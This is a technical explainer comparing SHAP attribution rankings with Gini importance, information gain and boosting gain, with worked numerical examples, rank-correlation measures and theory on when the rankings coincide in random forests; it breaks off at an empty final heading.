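# Attribution rankings, Gini importance and information gain: whether they should match and what agreement shows

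## What the three rankings measure

Feature importance scores rate how much each input matters to a prediction. A hospital that predicts heart disease from thirteen measurements may want to know which ones the prediction depends on most, and a geneticist with thousands of genes may want a short list to study in the laboratory. Researchers have devised many such scores, and an analyst can easily compute several for the same dataset.

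Attribution methods, of which SHAP is the best known, split each prediction of a trained model into contributions from the features, then rank the features by the average size of their contributions. Gini importance adds up how far each feature separated the classes inside a collection of decision trees. Information gain measures how much knowing one feature reduces uncertainty about the right answer, without using a model. Analysts often compare the resulting lists and take a match as reassurance and a mismatch as a sign of trouble. Whether this interpretation is justified depends on what went into each list.

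### Models, features and labels

*Machine Learning in Epidemiology* (Wright, Burk and colleagues, 2024) uses a dataset of 270 patients, with one row per patient. The 13 features are things a doctor can record before the diagnosis, such as age, the type of chest pain and the result of a thallium stress test. The label is the answer to be predicted, here whether the patient has heart disease. A learner is an algorithm that takes labelled rows and returns a model, which is a function that turns features into a prediction. The model can make a prediction for any row, labelled or not.

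Many of the models in this field are decision trees. A tree-growing algorithm starts with all the rows, finds the question about a single feature ("is age above 54?") that best separates the labels, splits the rows by the answer, and repeats the search in each part until a stopping rule applies. Because single trees are unstable, a random forest grows many of them and averages their outputs. Each tree is grown on a random resample of the rows, and each split considers only a random subset of the features. Boosting grows trees one after another, fitting each to the errors left by the earlier trees.

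Importance can be local or global. A local score describes a feature's role in one prediction, such as a patient's high risk score, while a global score summarises its role over a whole dataset. Attributions are local and become global when averaged, but Gini importance and information gain are global from the start.

### SHAP, worked by hand

An attribution method takes a model and one row and returns a number for each feature. SHAP gets its numbers from the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its players. With $M$ features in a set $F$, the attribution to feature $i$ is

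$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq F\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(M-|S|-1)!}{M!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr]$$

Here $S$ is a group of features whose values are known, and $v(S)$ is the model's expected output given only those values. The bracket is the change in expected output from adding feature $i$ to $S$. The fraction in front is the share of all feature orderings in which exactly the members of $S$ come before $i$, so the sum is the average of this change over all orderings.

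In this example, which uses invented numbers, a model predicts the risk of heart disease from two yes-or-no features, whether a person is over 60 and whether they smoke. It predicts 10% for younger non-smokers, 20% for older non-smokers, 30% for younger smokers and 60% for older smokers, and the four groups are equally common. We will look at the 60% prediction for an older smoker.

When neither feature is known, the expected output is 30%, the mean of the four outputs. Knowing only that the person is over 60 raises it to 40%, the mean of 20 and 60. Knowing only that the person smokes raises it to 45%. If age comes first, age adds 10 points and smoking then adds 20. If smoking comes first, smoking adds 15 points and age then adds 15. Averaging the two orders gives 12.5 points for age and 17.5 for smoking. These add up to 30 points, the difference between the mean output and this prediction.

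The same arithmetic for all four kinds of people gives:

| Person | Model output | Attribution to age | Attribution to smoking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over 60, smokes | 60 | +12.5 | +17.5 |
| Over 60, does not smoke | 20 | +7.5 | −17.5 |
| Younger, smokes | 30 | −12.5 | +12.5 |
| Younger, does not smoke | 10 | −7.5 | −12.5 |

*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) proves that, for a fixed $v$, only the Shapley value has all three of the following properties. Local accuracy means that the attributions sum to the difference between the prediction and the base value. Missingness means that a feature missing from the input gets zero attribution. Consistency means that if a model changes so that a feature's contribution rises or stays the same whatever the other inputs, its attribution does not fall.

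The proof does not specify $v$, and there is more than one sensible way to treat the features left out. Interventional SHAP draws their values independently of the known ones. Conditional SHAP draws them from rows that resemble the known values. Sarpong and Commey (2026) point out in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* that the two versions agree only when the features are mutually independent, as they are in the table above. Suppose instead that older people smoke more, so that 40% of people are older smokers, 40% are younger non-smokers, and the two remaining groups make up 10% each. The mean output becomes 33%. For the older smoker, interventional SHAP gives age 11 points and smoking 16, while conditional SHAP gives 12.5 and 14.5. The model has not changed, but under the conditional version, learning that someone is over 60 also makes it more likely that they smoke, so age gets some of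 the credit for smoking.

The number of evaluations needed to compute exact Shapley values doubles with each added feature, so general-purpose software estimates them by sampling. In *Explainable AI for Trees*, Lundberg, Erion and colleagues (2019) presented TreeSHAP, an exact method for tree models that runs in polynomial time. Because of TreeSHAP, studies comparing SHAP with Gini importance can usually ignore sampling error. By default, TreeSHAP approximates the conditional version by following the tree's branches, with the interventional version as an option.

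### From single predictions to a ranking

Averaging the attributions as they stand would be useless for the heart disease model, because each column of the table sums to zero. The usual remedy is to drop the signs first. Kim, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *φ-Table*, write the global score for feature $j$ over $m$ rows as

$$I_j=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}|\phi_{ij}|$$

and sort the features by it. In the example with four equal groups, age scores 10 points and smoking 15, so smoking ranks first.

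Dropping the signs loses the direction of the effect, which matters little for a comparison with Gini importance or information gain, since neither has a direction. Averaging the absolute values also doesn't distinguish a small effect on everyone from a large effect on a few people. Lundberg and colleagues trained a mortality model on 14,407 people and 79 features and found that many medical test values had low global importance but very large attributions for a few people with extreme results.

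This calculation uses only the model and some rows of data, not the labels, which affect the attributions only through the model's training. For a linear model with independent features, Lundberg and Lee's formula gives feature $j$ an attribution of $w_j(x_j-E[x_j])$, its weight times the difference between its value and its mean. A feature that doesn't help predict the label still gets large attributions if its weight is large, and this is correct because the model's output does change with that feature. In *Statistical Significance of Feature Importance Rankings*, Goldwasser and Hooker (2024) contrast these attributions with scores based on a loss function, which require the label for every row. SAGE, a Shapley version of the loss-based scores, divides up the model's error instead of its output.

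### Impurity, entropy and information gain

Gini importance and information gain both begin with a group of labelled rows and a measure of how mixed it is. For two classes, with $p$ the share of positives, the measures are

$$\text{Gini impurity}=2p(1-p)$$

$$\text{entropy}=-p\log_2 p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

With two classes, Gini impurity and entropy are both zero when all the rows belong to one class and highest at an even mix, where Gini impurity is 0.5 and entropy is 1 bit. With more classes, Gini impurity is one minus the sum of the squared class shares. *Correlation and Unintended Biases on Univariate and Multivariate Decision Trees* (2023) describes Gini impurity as the expected probability of mislabelling a random row if one picks the label at random in proportion to the classes in the group. Entropy is the average number of yes-or-no questions needed to find out a row's label, using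 the best questioning scheme for a long run of rows.

A feature is useful if dividing the rows by its values leaves less mixed groups. Information gain puts this in bits. In the notation of *Approximating splits for decision trees quickly in sparse data streams* (2026), it is

$$I(i,D)=H(D)-H(D\mid i)$$

where $H(D)$ is the entropy of the label over the whole dataset and $H(D\mid i)$ is the average entropy within the groups that share a value of feature $i$, weighted by group size. Information theorists know the same quantity as the mutual information between feature and label. It takes one column of the data and the labels, and nothing else, so analysts can use it to thin out features before they train anything. A numeric feature such as cholesterol first needs bins, a threshold or some other estimate of its distribution, and the figure depends on that choice.

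Replacing entropy with Gini impurity in the same subtraction gives the Gini reduction. Tree-growing algorithms score candidate splits by information gain or Gini reduction. *Harnessing the Power of Choices in Decision Tree Learning* (2023) treats entropy and Gini impurity as cases of one type of function, which is concave in $p$, symmetric about one half, and zero at 0 and 1. ID3 and C4.5 use entropy, and CART uses Gini impurity.

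### Two features that the criteria order differently

The two curves are similar and often rank the same feature higher, but they can give different rankings even in a small example.

Suppose a dataset has 200 rows, 100 positive and 100 negative. Feature A splits them into two groups of 100, one with 75 positives and 25 negatives and the other with 25 positives and 75 negatives. Feature B splits them into a group of 36 positives and a group with the other 64 positives and all 100 negatives.

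Gini impurity is 0.5 before any split. Each of A's groups has an impurity of 2 × 0.75 × 0.25 = 0.375, so A reduces impurity by 0.125. B's pure group has an impurity of zero. Its mixed group of 164 rows has a positive share of 0.390 and an impurity of 0.476. Weighting that impurity by the group's share of the rows gives 0.476 × 164/200 = 0.390, so B reduces impurity by 0.110 and ranks below A by Gini.

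The starting entropy is 1 bit. Each of A's groups has an entropy of 0.811 bits, so A's gain is 0.189. B's mixed group has an entropy of 0.965 bits, or 0.791 after applying the same weight, so B's gain is 0.209. B is therefore the better feature by information gain.

Doubling Gini impurity, so that it peaks at 1 like entropy, shows why. At A's 75/25 mix, doubled Gini is 0.75 and entropy is 0.811. The two measures are equal for pure groups and for evenly mixed ones, and B's groups are close to those cases. One is pure, and the other is near enough to even that doubled Gini is 0.952 and entropy is 0.965. Switching from doubled Gini to entropy therefore raises A's impurity much more than B's. In *Some properties of splitting criteria*, Breiman (1996) studied the general question of which division of the rows maximises each criterion, and also reported that Gini and entropy give different answers.

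Gini importance and information gain order A and B differently on these rows, so an attribution ranking can match at most one of them. Which one it matches depends on the model. Suppose that A and B are unrelated within each class, so that 27 of B's 36 isolated positives fall in A's mostly positive group and 9 in the other, and that a model outputs the true share of positives for each combination of A and B. Conditional SHAP then gives A a mean absolute attribution of 0.223 and B 0.158, which is the Gini order. On the same data, a model that used only B would rank B first.

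### Gains added up inside a tree

Information gain takes each feature by itself, over all the rows. Gini importance takes a feature where the trees happened to use it. *From global to local MDI variable importances for random forests* (2021) sets out the calculation. For every split $t$, subtract the weighted impurity of the two child groups from the impurity of the parent group to get $\Delta i(t)$, multiply by $p(t)$, the share of all rows that reach the split, add up the results for all the splits on feature $j$, and average over the $N_T$ trees:

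$$\mathrm{Imp}(j)=\frac{1}{N_T}\sum_{T}\;\sum_{t\in T:\;t\text{ splits on }j}p(t)\,\Delta i(t)$$

Gini importance is impurity importance, also called mean decrease in impurity (MDI), computed with Gini impurity. *Context-dependent feature analysis with random forests* (2016) credits MDI to Leo Breiman's 2001 work on random forests. MDI can use any impurity measure. *Understanding Random Forests* (2014) extends its theory from entropy to Gini impurity, and to variance when the label is a number.

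A feature's Gini reduction in a tree can differ from its reduction when used alone, as features A and B show. We still assume that they are unrelated within each class, and we grow a tree that uses both. If the tree splits on A first, A reduces Gini impurity by its full 0.125. B then splits each of A's two groups and reduces impurity by a total of 0.079, less than the 0.110 it achieves alone, because A's split has already removed some of the impurity that B's would have removed. If the tree splits on B first, B's reduction is 0.110 and A's is 0.094. Both trees reduce impurity by 0.204 in total and make the same prediction for every row, but they rank the two features in opposite orders.

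An algorithm that picks the best split at each step splits on A first under Gini and on B first under entropy. In the entropy tree, B then gets 0.209 bits of credit and A gets 0.148, so the small difference between the criteria at the first split becomes a much clearer gap. With many randomised trees, the order of splits varies and some of this evens out. Lundberg and colleagues note that summed gains recover the mutual information between features and label in the limit of infinitely many totally random, fully grown trees, but ordinary forests don't meet those conditions.

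These quantities are easy to confuse because their names are used loosely. *Decision Trees*, a guide from the widely used Python library scikit-learn, describes CART as choosing the split with the largest "information gain" at each node, though CART's usual criterion is Gini. Below, information gain always means the one-feature quantity computed over the full dataset.

### The "gain" of boosting libraries

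Boosting libraries report a score called gain, and it is something else again. Chen and Guestrin (2016), in *XGBoost*, the paper behind one of the most popular of these libraries, derive the value of a split from the training loss, the measure of error that the algorithm tries to reduce:

$$\text{gain}=\tfrac12\bigl[s(\text{left})+s(\text{right})-s(\text{parent})\bigr]-\gamma,\qquad\text{where } s=\frac{G^2}{H+\lambda}$$

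$G$ is the sum, over the rows of a group, of the first derivatives of the loss with respect to the current prediction, and $H$ is the sum of the second derivatives. The score $s$ therefore describes one group, and is computed for the parent and for each of its two child groups. The constants $\lambda$ and $\gamma$ penalise complicated trees. Chen and Guestrin say the underlying score is like an impurity score but works for a wider range of objectives. Perhaps because of this similarity, the two are often classed together. For example, *midr* (Asashiba, Kozuma and Iwasawa, 2025) lists the xgboost package with two random forest packages as software that totals reductions in node impurity.

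The grouping is harmless for a single tree. Scikit-learn's guide shows that choosing splits by entropy is the same as minimising log loss, the standard penalty for wrong probabilities. Boosting differs because its formula uses a quadratic approximation of the loss, and every tree after the first is fitted to the remaining error.

The approximation alone can change a ranking. For the first tree, with log loss, a starting prediction of one half for every row, and both penalties at zero, each positive row has a first derivative of −0.5, each negative row has +0.5, and every row has a second derivative of 0.25. The formula then gives a gain of 25 for A and 21.95 for B, exactly 200 times their Gini reductions. If each group predicted its own share of positives, the true fall in log loss would be 26.2 for A and 28.9 for B, so B would rank first, as it does under information gain. A library that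 minimises log loss can therefore report a "gain" that ranks features in the same order as Gini reduction.

Packages also combine the gains in different ways. XGBoost's *Feature importance*, the documentation for its R version, defines a feature's gain as its share of the total gain over all splits. ELI5, a Python tool for inspecting models, uses the average gain per split by default. Two analysts can therefore report different "gain rankings" for the same trained model. For example, a feature with 100 splits worth 2 each ranks above one with 5 splits worth 10 each by total gain (200 to 50), but below it by average gain (2 to 10).

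### Ingredients and units

| Measure | Trained model? | Labels at the scoring step? | Tree? | Units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean absolute SHAP | Yes, of any kind | No | No, though TreeSHAP needs one | Those of the model's output, such as probability or log-odds |
| Gini importance | Yes | Yes, the training labels | Yes | Gini impurity, a probability of mislabelling |
| Impurity importance with entropy | Yes | Yes, the training labels | Yes | Bits |
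| Information gain | No | Yes | No | Bits |
| Boosting gain | Yes | Yes, through the loss | Yes | Training loss, or a share of the total |

No conversion factor links a SHAP score of 0.2 in log-odds to an information gain of 0.2 bits, so comparisons discard the values and keep the order. This suits how people use the scores. Goldwasser and Hooker observe that a scientist choosing genes for further study cares more about which genes rank highest than about their exact scores.

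### Measuring how far two rankings agree

Spearman's and Kendall's rank correlations both run from −1 for reversed orders, through about 0 for unrelated ones, to 1 for identical orders. For $n$ features without ties they are

$$\rho=1-\frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}\qquad\qquad\tau=\frac{C-D}{n(n-1)/2}$$

In Spearman's $\rho$, $d_i$ is the difference between feature $i$'s positions in the two lists. In Kendall's $\tau$, $C$ is the number of feature pairs that appear in the same order in both lists, and $D$ is the number that appear in opposite orders. Top-k overlap is the number of features in the first $k$ of both lists, divided by $k$.

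Suppose SHAP and Gini importance rank five features like this:

| Feature | SHAP rank | Gini rank | Difference | Squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| W | 2 | 4 | −2 | 4 |
| X | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Y | 4 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Z | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 |

The squared rank differences sum to 6, so ρ = 1 − 36/120 = 0.7. The lists disagree on the order of two of the ten pairs, W with X and W with Y, so τ = (8 − 2)/10 = 0.6. The top-2 overlap is one half, since only V is in the top two of both lists, and the top-3 overlap is two thirds.

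All these numbers describe the same two lists, but a paper that reported only one of them would leave a different impression from a paper that reported another. Kendall's τ is usually smaller than Spearman's ρ, so a τ of 0.6 in one study and a ρ of 0.7 in another may reflect the same amount of agreement. Neither correlation accounts for where in the list a disagreement falls. Swapping the first two of five features gives ρ = 0.9, and so does swapping the last two, but only the first swap changes which feature ranks as most important. Top-k overlap detects that change when k = 1, but it ignores the order within the top k and everything below it.

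Short rankings can also agree by chance. Of the 120 possible orderings of five features, 14 have a Spearman correlation of 0.7 or more with any given ordering, so two unrelated rankings would reach that level about 12% of the time. In long rankings, hundreds of features may tie at zero because the forest never splits on them. The usual fix is to give tied features their average position and compute an ordinary correlation on the positions, but a large block of ties can then dominate the result.

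Attribution methods do not agree closely with each other. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six of them on four tasks, in which the median Spearman correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. Those rankings were for single predictions, and averaging over a dataset may reduce some of the differences. Still, it is hard to call a correlation of 0.5 between SHAP and Gini importance low without knowing how well SHAP matches other attribution methods on the same model.

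## When theory says the rankings coincide

In an idealised forest, where the trees choose their splits at random and both the trees and the data are unlimited, impurity importance is a Shapley value, as SHAP is. The two rankings can still differ because the two Shapley values divide up different quantities. They are guaranteed to match only under further conditions on the data and the model.

### Forests that split at random

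In *Understanding variable importances in forests of randomized trees*, Louppe, Wehenkel and colleagues (2013) studied totally randomised trees. At each node, the algorithm picks a feature at random from those not yet used on that branch and creates one child node for each of the feature's values. A branch ends only when it has used all $p$ features. The labels don't affect the shape of the tree and are used only to measure how much each split reduces impurity, which is defined as entropy. The features and the label are categorical.

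With infinitely many such trees and an infinitely large training set, the importance of feature $X_m$ is

$$\mathrm{Imp}(X_m)=\sum_{k=0}^{p-1}\frac{1}{\binom{p}{k}(p-k)}\sum_{|B|=k}I(X_m;Y\mid B)$$

The inner sum runs over all sets $B$ of $k$ features other than $X_m$. The conditional mutual information $I(X_m;Y\mid B)$ is the average information gain of $X_m$ within groups of rows that share the same values of the features in $B$, weighted by group size. When $B$ is empty, it is the ordinary information gain.

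The weights come from counting branches. The chance that a branch tests $k$ particular features in a particular order, and then tests $X_m$, is

$$\frac1p\cdot\frac1{p-1}\cdots\frac1{p-k}$$

The order of the earlier tests does not affect which rows reach the node, so Louppe and colleagues sum over all $k!$ orders, which gives the weight in the formula. With three features, the information gain of $X_m$ alone has weight 1/3, the two terms with one other feature known have weight 1/6 each, and the term with both others known has weight 1/3.

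They also proved that the importances of all the features in these forests add up to the information that the features jointly carry about the label. They showed that a feature has zero importance exactly when it is irrelevant, meaning that it adds no information about the label whatever else is known, and that adding or removing irrelevant features doesn't change the importance of the others. The formula also holds for Gini impurity, with Gini reductions in place of the information terms. *Importance measures derived from random forests* (2021) notes that the impurity measure affects only the importances computed from totally randomised trees, not the structure of the trees.

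Information gain is only one term of the sum, so it can leave out information that the other terms measure. Suppose the label is 1 when exactly one of two fair coin flips is heads. Neither flip alone gives any information about the label, so each has an information gain of zero. Once the other flip is known, each gives one bit, so each has an importance of half a bit.

The two rankings must be identical for a forest of random one-split trees. Louppe and colleagues showed that stopping the random trees at depth $q$ keeps only the first $q$ terms of the outer sum. At depth one, the only term left is the information gain divided by $p$, which ranks features in the same order as information gain.

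### The Shapley value of label information

In *From global to local MDI variable importances for random forests*, Antonio Sutera, Louppe and colleagues gave a short proof that the formula is a Shapley value.

1. Treat the features as players, and let the worth of a group $S$ be the information it carries about the label, $v(S)=I(Y;S)=H(Y)-H(Y\mid S)$. A group with no features is worth zero.
2. Adding $X_m$ to the group raises its worth by $H(Y\mid S)-H(Y\mid S,X_m)$, because the two $H(Y)$ terms cancel. This difference is $I(X_m;Y\mid S)$.
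3. Put this into the Shapley formula. The value of $X_m$ is then the sum, over all groups $S$ of other features, of $\frac{|S|!\,(p-|S|-1)!}{p!}\,I(X_m;Y\mid S)$.
4. Collect the groups of the same size $k$. They all have the weight $\frac{k!\,(p-k-1)!}{p!}$, which equals $\frac{1}{\binom{p}{k}(p-k)}$, the weight that Louppe and colleagues found by counting branches.

The rankings coincide for an infinite forest of totally randomised trees because each branch tests the features in a random order. Averaging over the forest therefore averages over random orders, as the Shapley value does.

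SHAP averages over the same feature orders but defines a group's worth differently, as the model's expected output for one row, calculated without using the labels. The shared formula therefore does not guarantee that the two sets of numbers, or their rankings, will match.

Features A and B from the splitting example show that the order can differ even in the ideal case. An infinite forest of totally randomised trees would output the true share of positives for each combination of A and B, and conditional SHAP ranks A first for that model. Entropy importance, which averages each feature's entropy reduction over the two orders of splitting, ranks B first, with 0.188 bits against 0.168 for A. Neither ranking contains sampling error. Gini importance agrees with SHAP here, at 0.109 for A and 0.094 for B.

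### A noisy copy

Ordinary forests split each node on the best of $K$ randomly drawn features. Totally randomised trees are the case $K=1$. When $K=p$, the total number of features, the algorithm always splits on the best feature available.

In an example adapted from Louppe and colleagues, the label $Y$ equals $X_1$, a fair coin flip, and $X_2$ is a copy of $X_1$ that is correct 90% of the time. $X_1$ alone carries the full 1 bit of information about the label, so $X_2$ adds nothing once $X_1$ is known. $X_2$ alone carries 0.531 bits, and $X_1$ then adds the remaining 0.469.

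With random splitting, half the trees start with each feature:

$$\mathrm{Imp}(X_1)=\tfrac12(1+0.469)=0.73\qquad \mathrm{Imp}(X_2)=\tfrac12(0.531+0)=0.27$$

With $K=2$, every tree splits on $X_1$ first. The resulting groups are pure, so $X_2$ has nothing left to explain, and the importances are 1 for $X_1$ and 0 for $X_2$. Louppe and colleagues call this masking. It persists even when $X_2$ is a better copy. If $X_2$ were correct 99% of the time, random splitting would give 0.54 and 0.46, but always choosing the best split would still give 1 and 0.

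Masking also makes a feature's importance depend on features unrelated to the label. If we add a column of pure noise and keep $K=2$, the algorithm draws $X_2$ and the noise at the root a third of the time, and $X_2$ then gets the first split. The importance of $X_2$ rises from 0 to 0.18 bits, and that of $X_1$ falls to 0.82.

### What survives when trees choose the best split

Two of the Shapley properties hold for any $K$. The importances of fully grown trees add up to the total information about the label, as the scores 1 and 0 do above, and an irrelevant feature gets zero. But a zero score no longer implies that a feature is irrelevant, since $X_2$ is relevant and gets zero. A feature that carries information about the label found in no combination of the others always gets a positive score.

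Symmetry can fail. It requires equal scores for two features that are equally informative in every context, but this informativeness is averaged over the values of the features already known. A tree chooses its split separately in each node, where those features have particular values, so it may choose one of the two more often.

Strong monotonicity, which the SHAP literature calls consistency, fails too. Sutera and colleagues give an example with two labels, $Y_1$ and $Y_2$, and two yes-or-no features. The table lists the scores for $X_1$ in bits.

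| Label | $X_1$ alone | $X_1$ once $X_2$ is known | Importance, random splits | Importance, best split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $Y_1$ | 0.091 | 0.269 | 0.180 | 0.091 |
| $Y_2$ | 0.002 | 0.243 | 0.123 | 0.243 |

$X_1$ is more informative about $Y_1$ than about $Y_2$ in both contexts, and random splitting therefore gives it more importance for $Y_1$. Choosing the best split reverses this order because $X_1$ comes first in the tree for $Y_1$ and is credited only with what it explains alone. In the tree for $Y_2$, it comes second, after a feature that is slightly better alone, and is credited with the larger amount it explains in that position.

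Louppe and colleagues point out that best-split trees are still sensible when data is limited. Nobody can then estimate every conditional term, so it is reasonable to split on the features that look most promising, even if this introduces some bias.

### Impurity importance for a single row

SHAP starts from single predictions, and impurity importance has a version that does so too. Sutera and colleagues define the local impurity importance of feature $j$ for a row $x$ as

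$$\mathrm{Imp}(j,x)=\frac{1}{N_T}\sum_T\sum_t\bigl[i(t)-i(t_x)\bigr]$$

The inner sum runs over the nodes $t$ on the row's path that split on $j$, and $t_x$ is the child that the row enters. Averaging these scores over the training rows gives exactly the ordinary impurity importance, because a node that handles 30% of the rows contributes to 30% of the local scores, which reproduces the weight $p(t)$ in the global formula. In a forest of totally randomised trees with unlimited data, the local score is a Shapley value for the game $v(S)=H(Y)-H(Y\mid S=x_S)$.

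Local scores can be negative. Suppose a quarter of the rows are positive, and a single yes-or-no feature splits all the rows into equal halves, one with no positives and one with 50% positives. The entropy before the split is 0.811 bits. It falls to zero in the pure half, so each row there scores +0.81, and rises to 1 bit in the mixed half, so each row there scores −0.19. The average score over all rows is the feature's information gain, 0.31 bits.

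SHAP measures how far the feature moves the prediction, so it gives the same two rows attributions of equal size. The mean predicted probability is 0.25, and the feature moves it to 0 in one half and to 0.5 in the other, so the attributions are −0.25 and +0.25. Local impurity importance instead measures the reduction in uncertainty, which occurs only in the half where the prediction moves to 0.

An older method by Ando Saabas falls between these two. It follows a row down the tree and credits each feature with the change in the model's expected output at that feature's splits. Local impurity importance follows the same path but records the change in impurity instead of the change in output. TreeSHAP explains the output, as Saabas's method does, but averages over all orders of the features instead of using only the order on the path.

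Crediting features in a single order biases Saabas's scores in the same way as impurity importance. Take a label that is 1 only when two fair coin flips are both heads, and a tree that splits on the first flip and then on the second. For a row with two heads, the expected output goes from 0.25 to 0.5 to 1, so Saabas gives the flips 0.25 and 0.5. Entropy importance gives them 0.31 and 0.5 bits. The flips play identical roles, and SHAP gives each 0.375. Lundberg and colleagues found the same bias against features near the root in larger trees of this kind. They also proved that the bias vanishes in an infinite forest of totally random, fully grown trees on yes-or-no features, where Saabas's scores equal the SHAP values. Random splitting therefore removes the bias from both Saabas's scores and impurity importance, though the two still measure different quantities.

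*Local MDI+* (2025) builds a local impurity score for ordinary tree ensembles using a connection between impurity importance and $R^2$, the share of variance that a linear regression explains.

### SAGE and the choice of what to divide

The Shapley proof does establish a match with SAGE, which divides up the model's loss. *Understanding Global Feature Contributions With Additive Importance Measures* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) defines the worth of a group of features as the fall in average loss when the model can use those features instead of giving everyone the mean prediction.

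Suppose the loss is cross-entropy (log loss for any number of classes) and the model outputs the true class probabilities for every row. Suppose also that we handle left-out features by averaging the model's outputs over values drawn from their distribution given the known features $S$. The average output is then the true probability given $S$, and its expected loss, in bits, is $H(Y\mid S)$. The mean prediction has an expected loss of $H(Y)$, so the group $S$ is worth $H(Y)-H(Y\mid S)=I(Y;S)$. This is the label-information game again, so SAGE equals the impurity importance of the ideal forest. For squared error, Covert and colleagues derive a similar formula, with reductions in variance replacing mutual information.

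In practice, Covert and colleagues' software draws the missing features independently of the known ones, because the conditional distribution is hard to sample. They acknowledge that this breaks the link with mutual information. A feature that the model never uses then gets a score of zero, however informative it is about the label, and two perfectly correlated features may get unequal scores.

The noisy copy shows the effect of each choice. A model that has learned the rule simply outputs $X_1$.

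| Score | $X_1$ | $X_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Information gain, bits | 1.00 | 0.53 |
| Entropy importance, random splits | 0.73 | 0.27 |
| Entropy importance, best split | 1.00 | 0 |
| SAGE, missing features drawn conditionally | 0.73 | 0.27 |
| SAGE, missing features drawn independently | 1.00 | 0 |
| Mean absolute SHAP, conditional | 0.34 | 0.20 |
| Mean absolute SHAP, interventional | 0.50 | 0 |

Every line puts $X_1$ first, so all these rankings agree perfectly, but some of the scores give $X_2$ zero importance and others don't. Interventional SHAP and independently sampled SAGE give it zero because the model doesn't use it, while the best-split forest does so because its trees split on $X_1$ at the root instead. In a larger dataset, a weak feature that the model uses would rank above $X_2$ by the scores that give $X_2$ zero, and might rank below it by the others.

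### Tests on LED segments and handwritten digits

Both research groups tested the theory on a small problem with a known answer. A seven-segment LED display shows one of the ten digits. The features are the seven segments, each on or off, and the label is the digit. Ten rows, one per digit, describe the problem completely, so the data have no sampling error. The total information is $\log_2 10=3.32$ bits.

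Louppe and colleagues grew 10,000 totally randomised trees, and for every segment the importances they measured were within 0.005 bits of the formula's values. They then raised $K$. The next table shows their importances as shares of the total, beside the shares that Sutera and colleagues report for mean absolute TreeSHAP values from separate forests of 1,000 trees on the same data.

| Segment | Impurity, $K=1$ | TreeSHAP, $K=1$ | Impurity, $K=7$ | TreeSHAP, $K=7$ |
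|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (top) | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| 2 (upper left) | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| 3 (upper right) | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| 4 (middle) | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.12 | 0.13 |
| 5 (lower left) | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 6 (lower right) | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| 7 (bottom) | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.11 |

The two scores are almost the same at both settings, partly because the LED problem makes agreement unusually likely. Every node in these trees holds some number $n$ of equally likely digits, so its entropy is $\log_2 n$ and the probability of the right digit is $1/n$. Impurity and output both depend only on $n$, so they improve together at every split that narrows down the digit, unlike in the earlier example with a mixed half and a pure half.

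Masking also appears at $K=7$, where trees only ever split on segment 2 or 5 at the root, and the importance shares of those two segments grow while most of the others shrink. Segments 3 and 4 swap places in the impurity ranking, as do 1 and 7, so its Spearman correlation with the ranking at $K=1$ is 0.93. TreeSHAP attributions shift in the same way. Forests at both settings classify all ten digit patterns correctly, but attributions also depend on a forest's predictions for the 118 on-off patterns that no digit produces, and the order of the splits affects those predictions. SHAP and impurity importance therefore agree at $K=7$, although both have moved away from the information that the segments carry. Sutera and colleagues saw the same shift in SAGE.

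For single rows, they compared local impurity importance with Saabas's method and TreeSHAP on six datasets, including the LED data and small images of handwritten digits. Each forest had 1,000 trees with $K=1$. The table shows each method's Spearman correlation with local impurity importance, averaged over rows.

| Dataset | Rows | Features | With Saabas | With TreeSHAP | Rows with TreeSHAP correlation of at least 0.75 |
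|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LED | 10 | 7 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 100% |
| LED, random sample | 200 | 7 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 100% |
| Digits | 1,797 | 64 | 0.90 | 0.89 | 99.6% |
| Iris | 150 | 4 | 0.89 | 0.88 | 92% |
| Wine | 178 | 13 | 0.84 | 0.85 | 82% |
| Breast cancer | 569 | 30 | 0.86 | 0.84 | 84% |

Chance doesn't explain figures this high. Even with only four features, as in the iris data, unrelated rankings would reach 0.75 one time in six. But the averages include a minority of rows, roughly 1% to 10% depending on the dataset, whose scores were uncorrelated. Sutera and colleagues suspect that the choice of output caused this, since TreeSHAP and Saabas explained the probability of the predicted class, while impurity covers all the classes.

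The experiment also used the conditions most likely to produce agreement, since both scores came from the same trees and $K=1$ is the setting the theory favours. Sutera and colleagues then raised $K$ on the LED and digits data. On the digits, the mean correlation stayed close to 1 for every pair of methods, though the spread between rows changed. None of these correlations compares global rankings, which require a further averaging step, with signs kept for impurity scores and dropped for SHAP values.

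### Data on which the rankings must match

The order of the splits doesn't matter if the features are independent and don't interact. Scornet (2020), in *Trees, forests, and impurity-based variable importance in regression*, proved that impurity importance then divides the variance of the output among the features without overlap. When features are dependent or interact, Scornet considers importance itself ill-defined.

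The step from there to SHAP is a short calculation. Let the probability of a positive label be a constant plus one term for each feature, $c+\sum_j g_j(x_j)$, where each $g_j$ averages zero. If the model outputs this probability, the SHAP value of feature $j$ is simply $\phi_j=g_j(x_j)$, in both the interventional and the conditional version. A label of 0 or 1 has variance $p(1-p)$, which is half its Gini impurity. Each split on $j$ removes only variance that comes from $g_j$, wherever in the tree it occurs, so once the trees are fully grown

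$$\text{Gini importance}(j)=2\,E\bigl[\phi_j^2\bigr]$$

Gini importance is therefore twice the mean *squared* attribution, whatever $K$ is. The usual SHAP ranking uses the mean absolute attribution. Squaring gives more weight to features with large effects on a few rows, so the two rankings can still differ unless all features' attributions have the same distribution up to scale.

Yes-or-no features that split the rows evenly meet that condition. Suppose one such feature moves the probability up or down by 0.2 from a base of 0.5, and another, independent of it, moves it by 0.1. Their mean absolute SHAP values are 0.2 and 0.1, their Gini importances are 0.08 and 0.02, and their information gains are 0.119 and 0.029 bits. For such features, all three scores increase with the size of the effect, so the rankings are the same.

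### Conditions for a match

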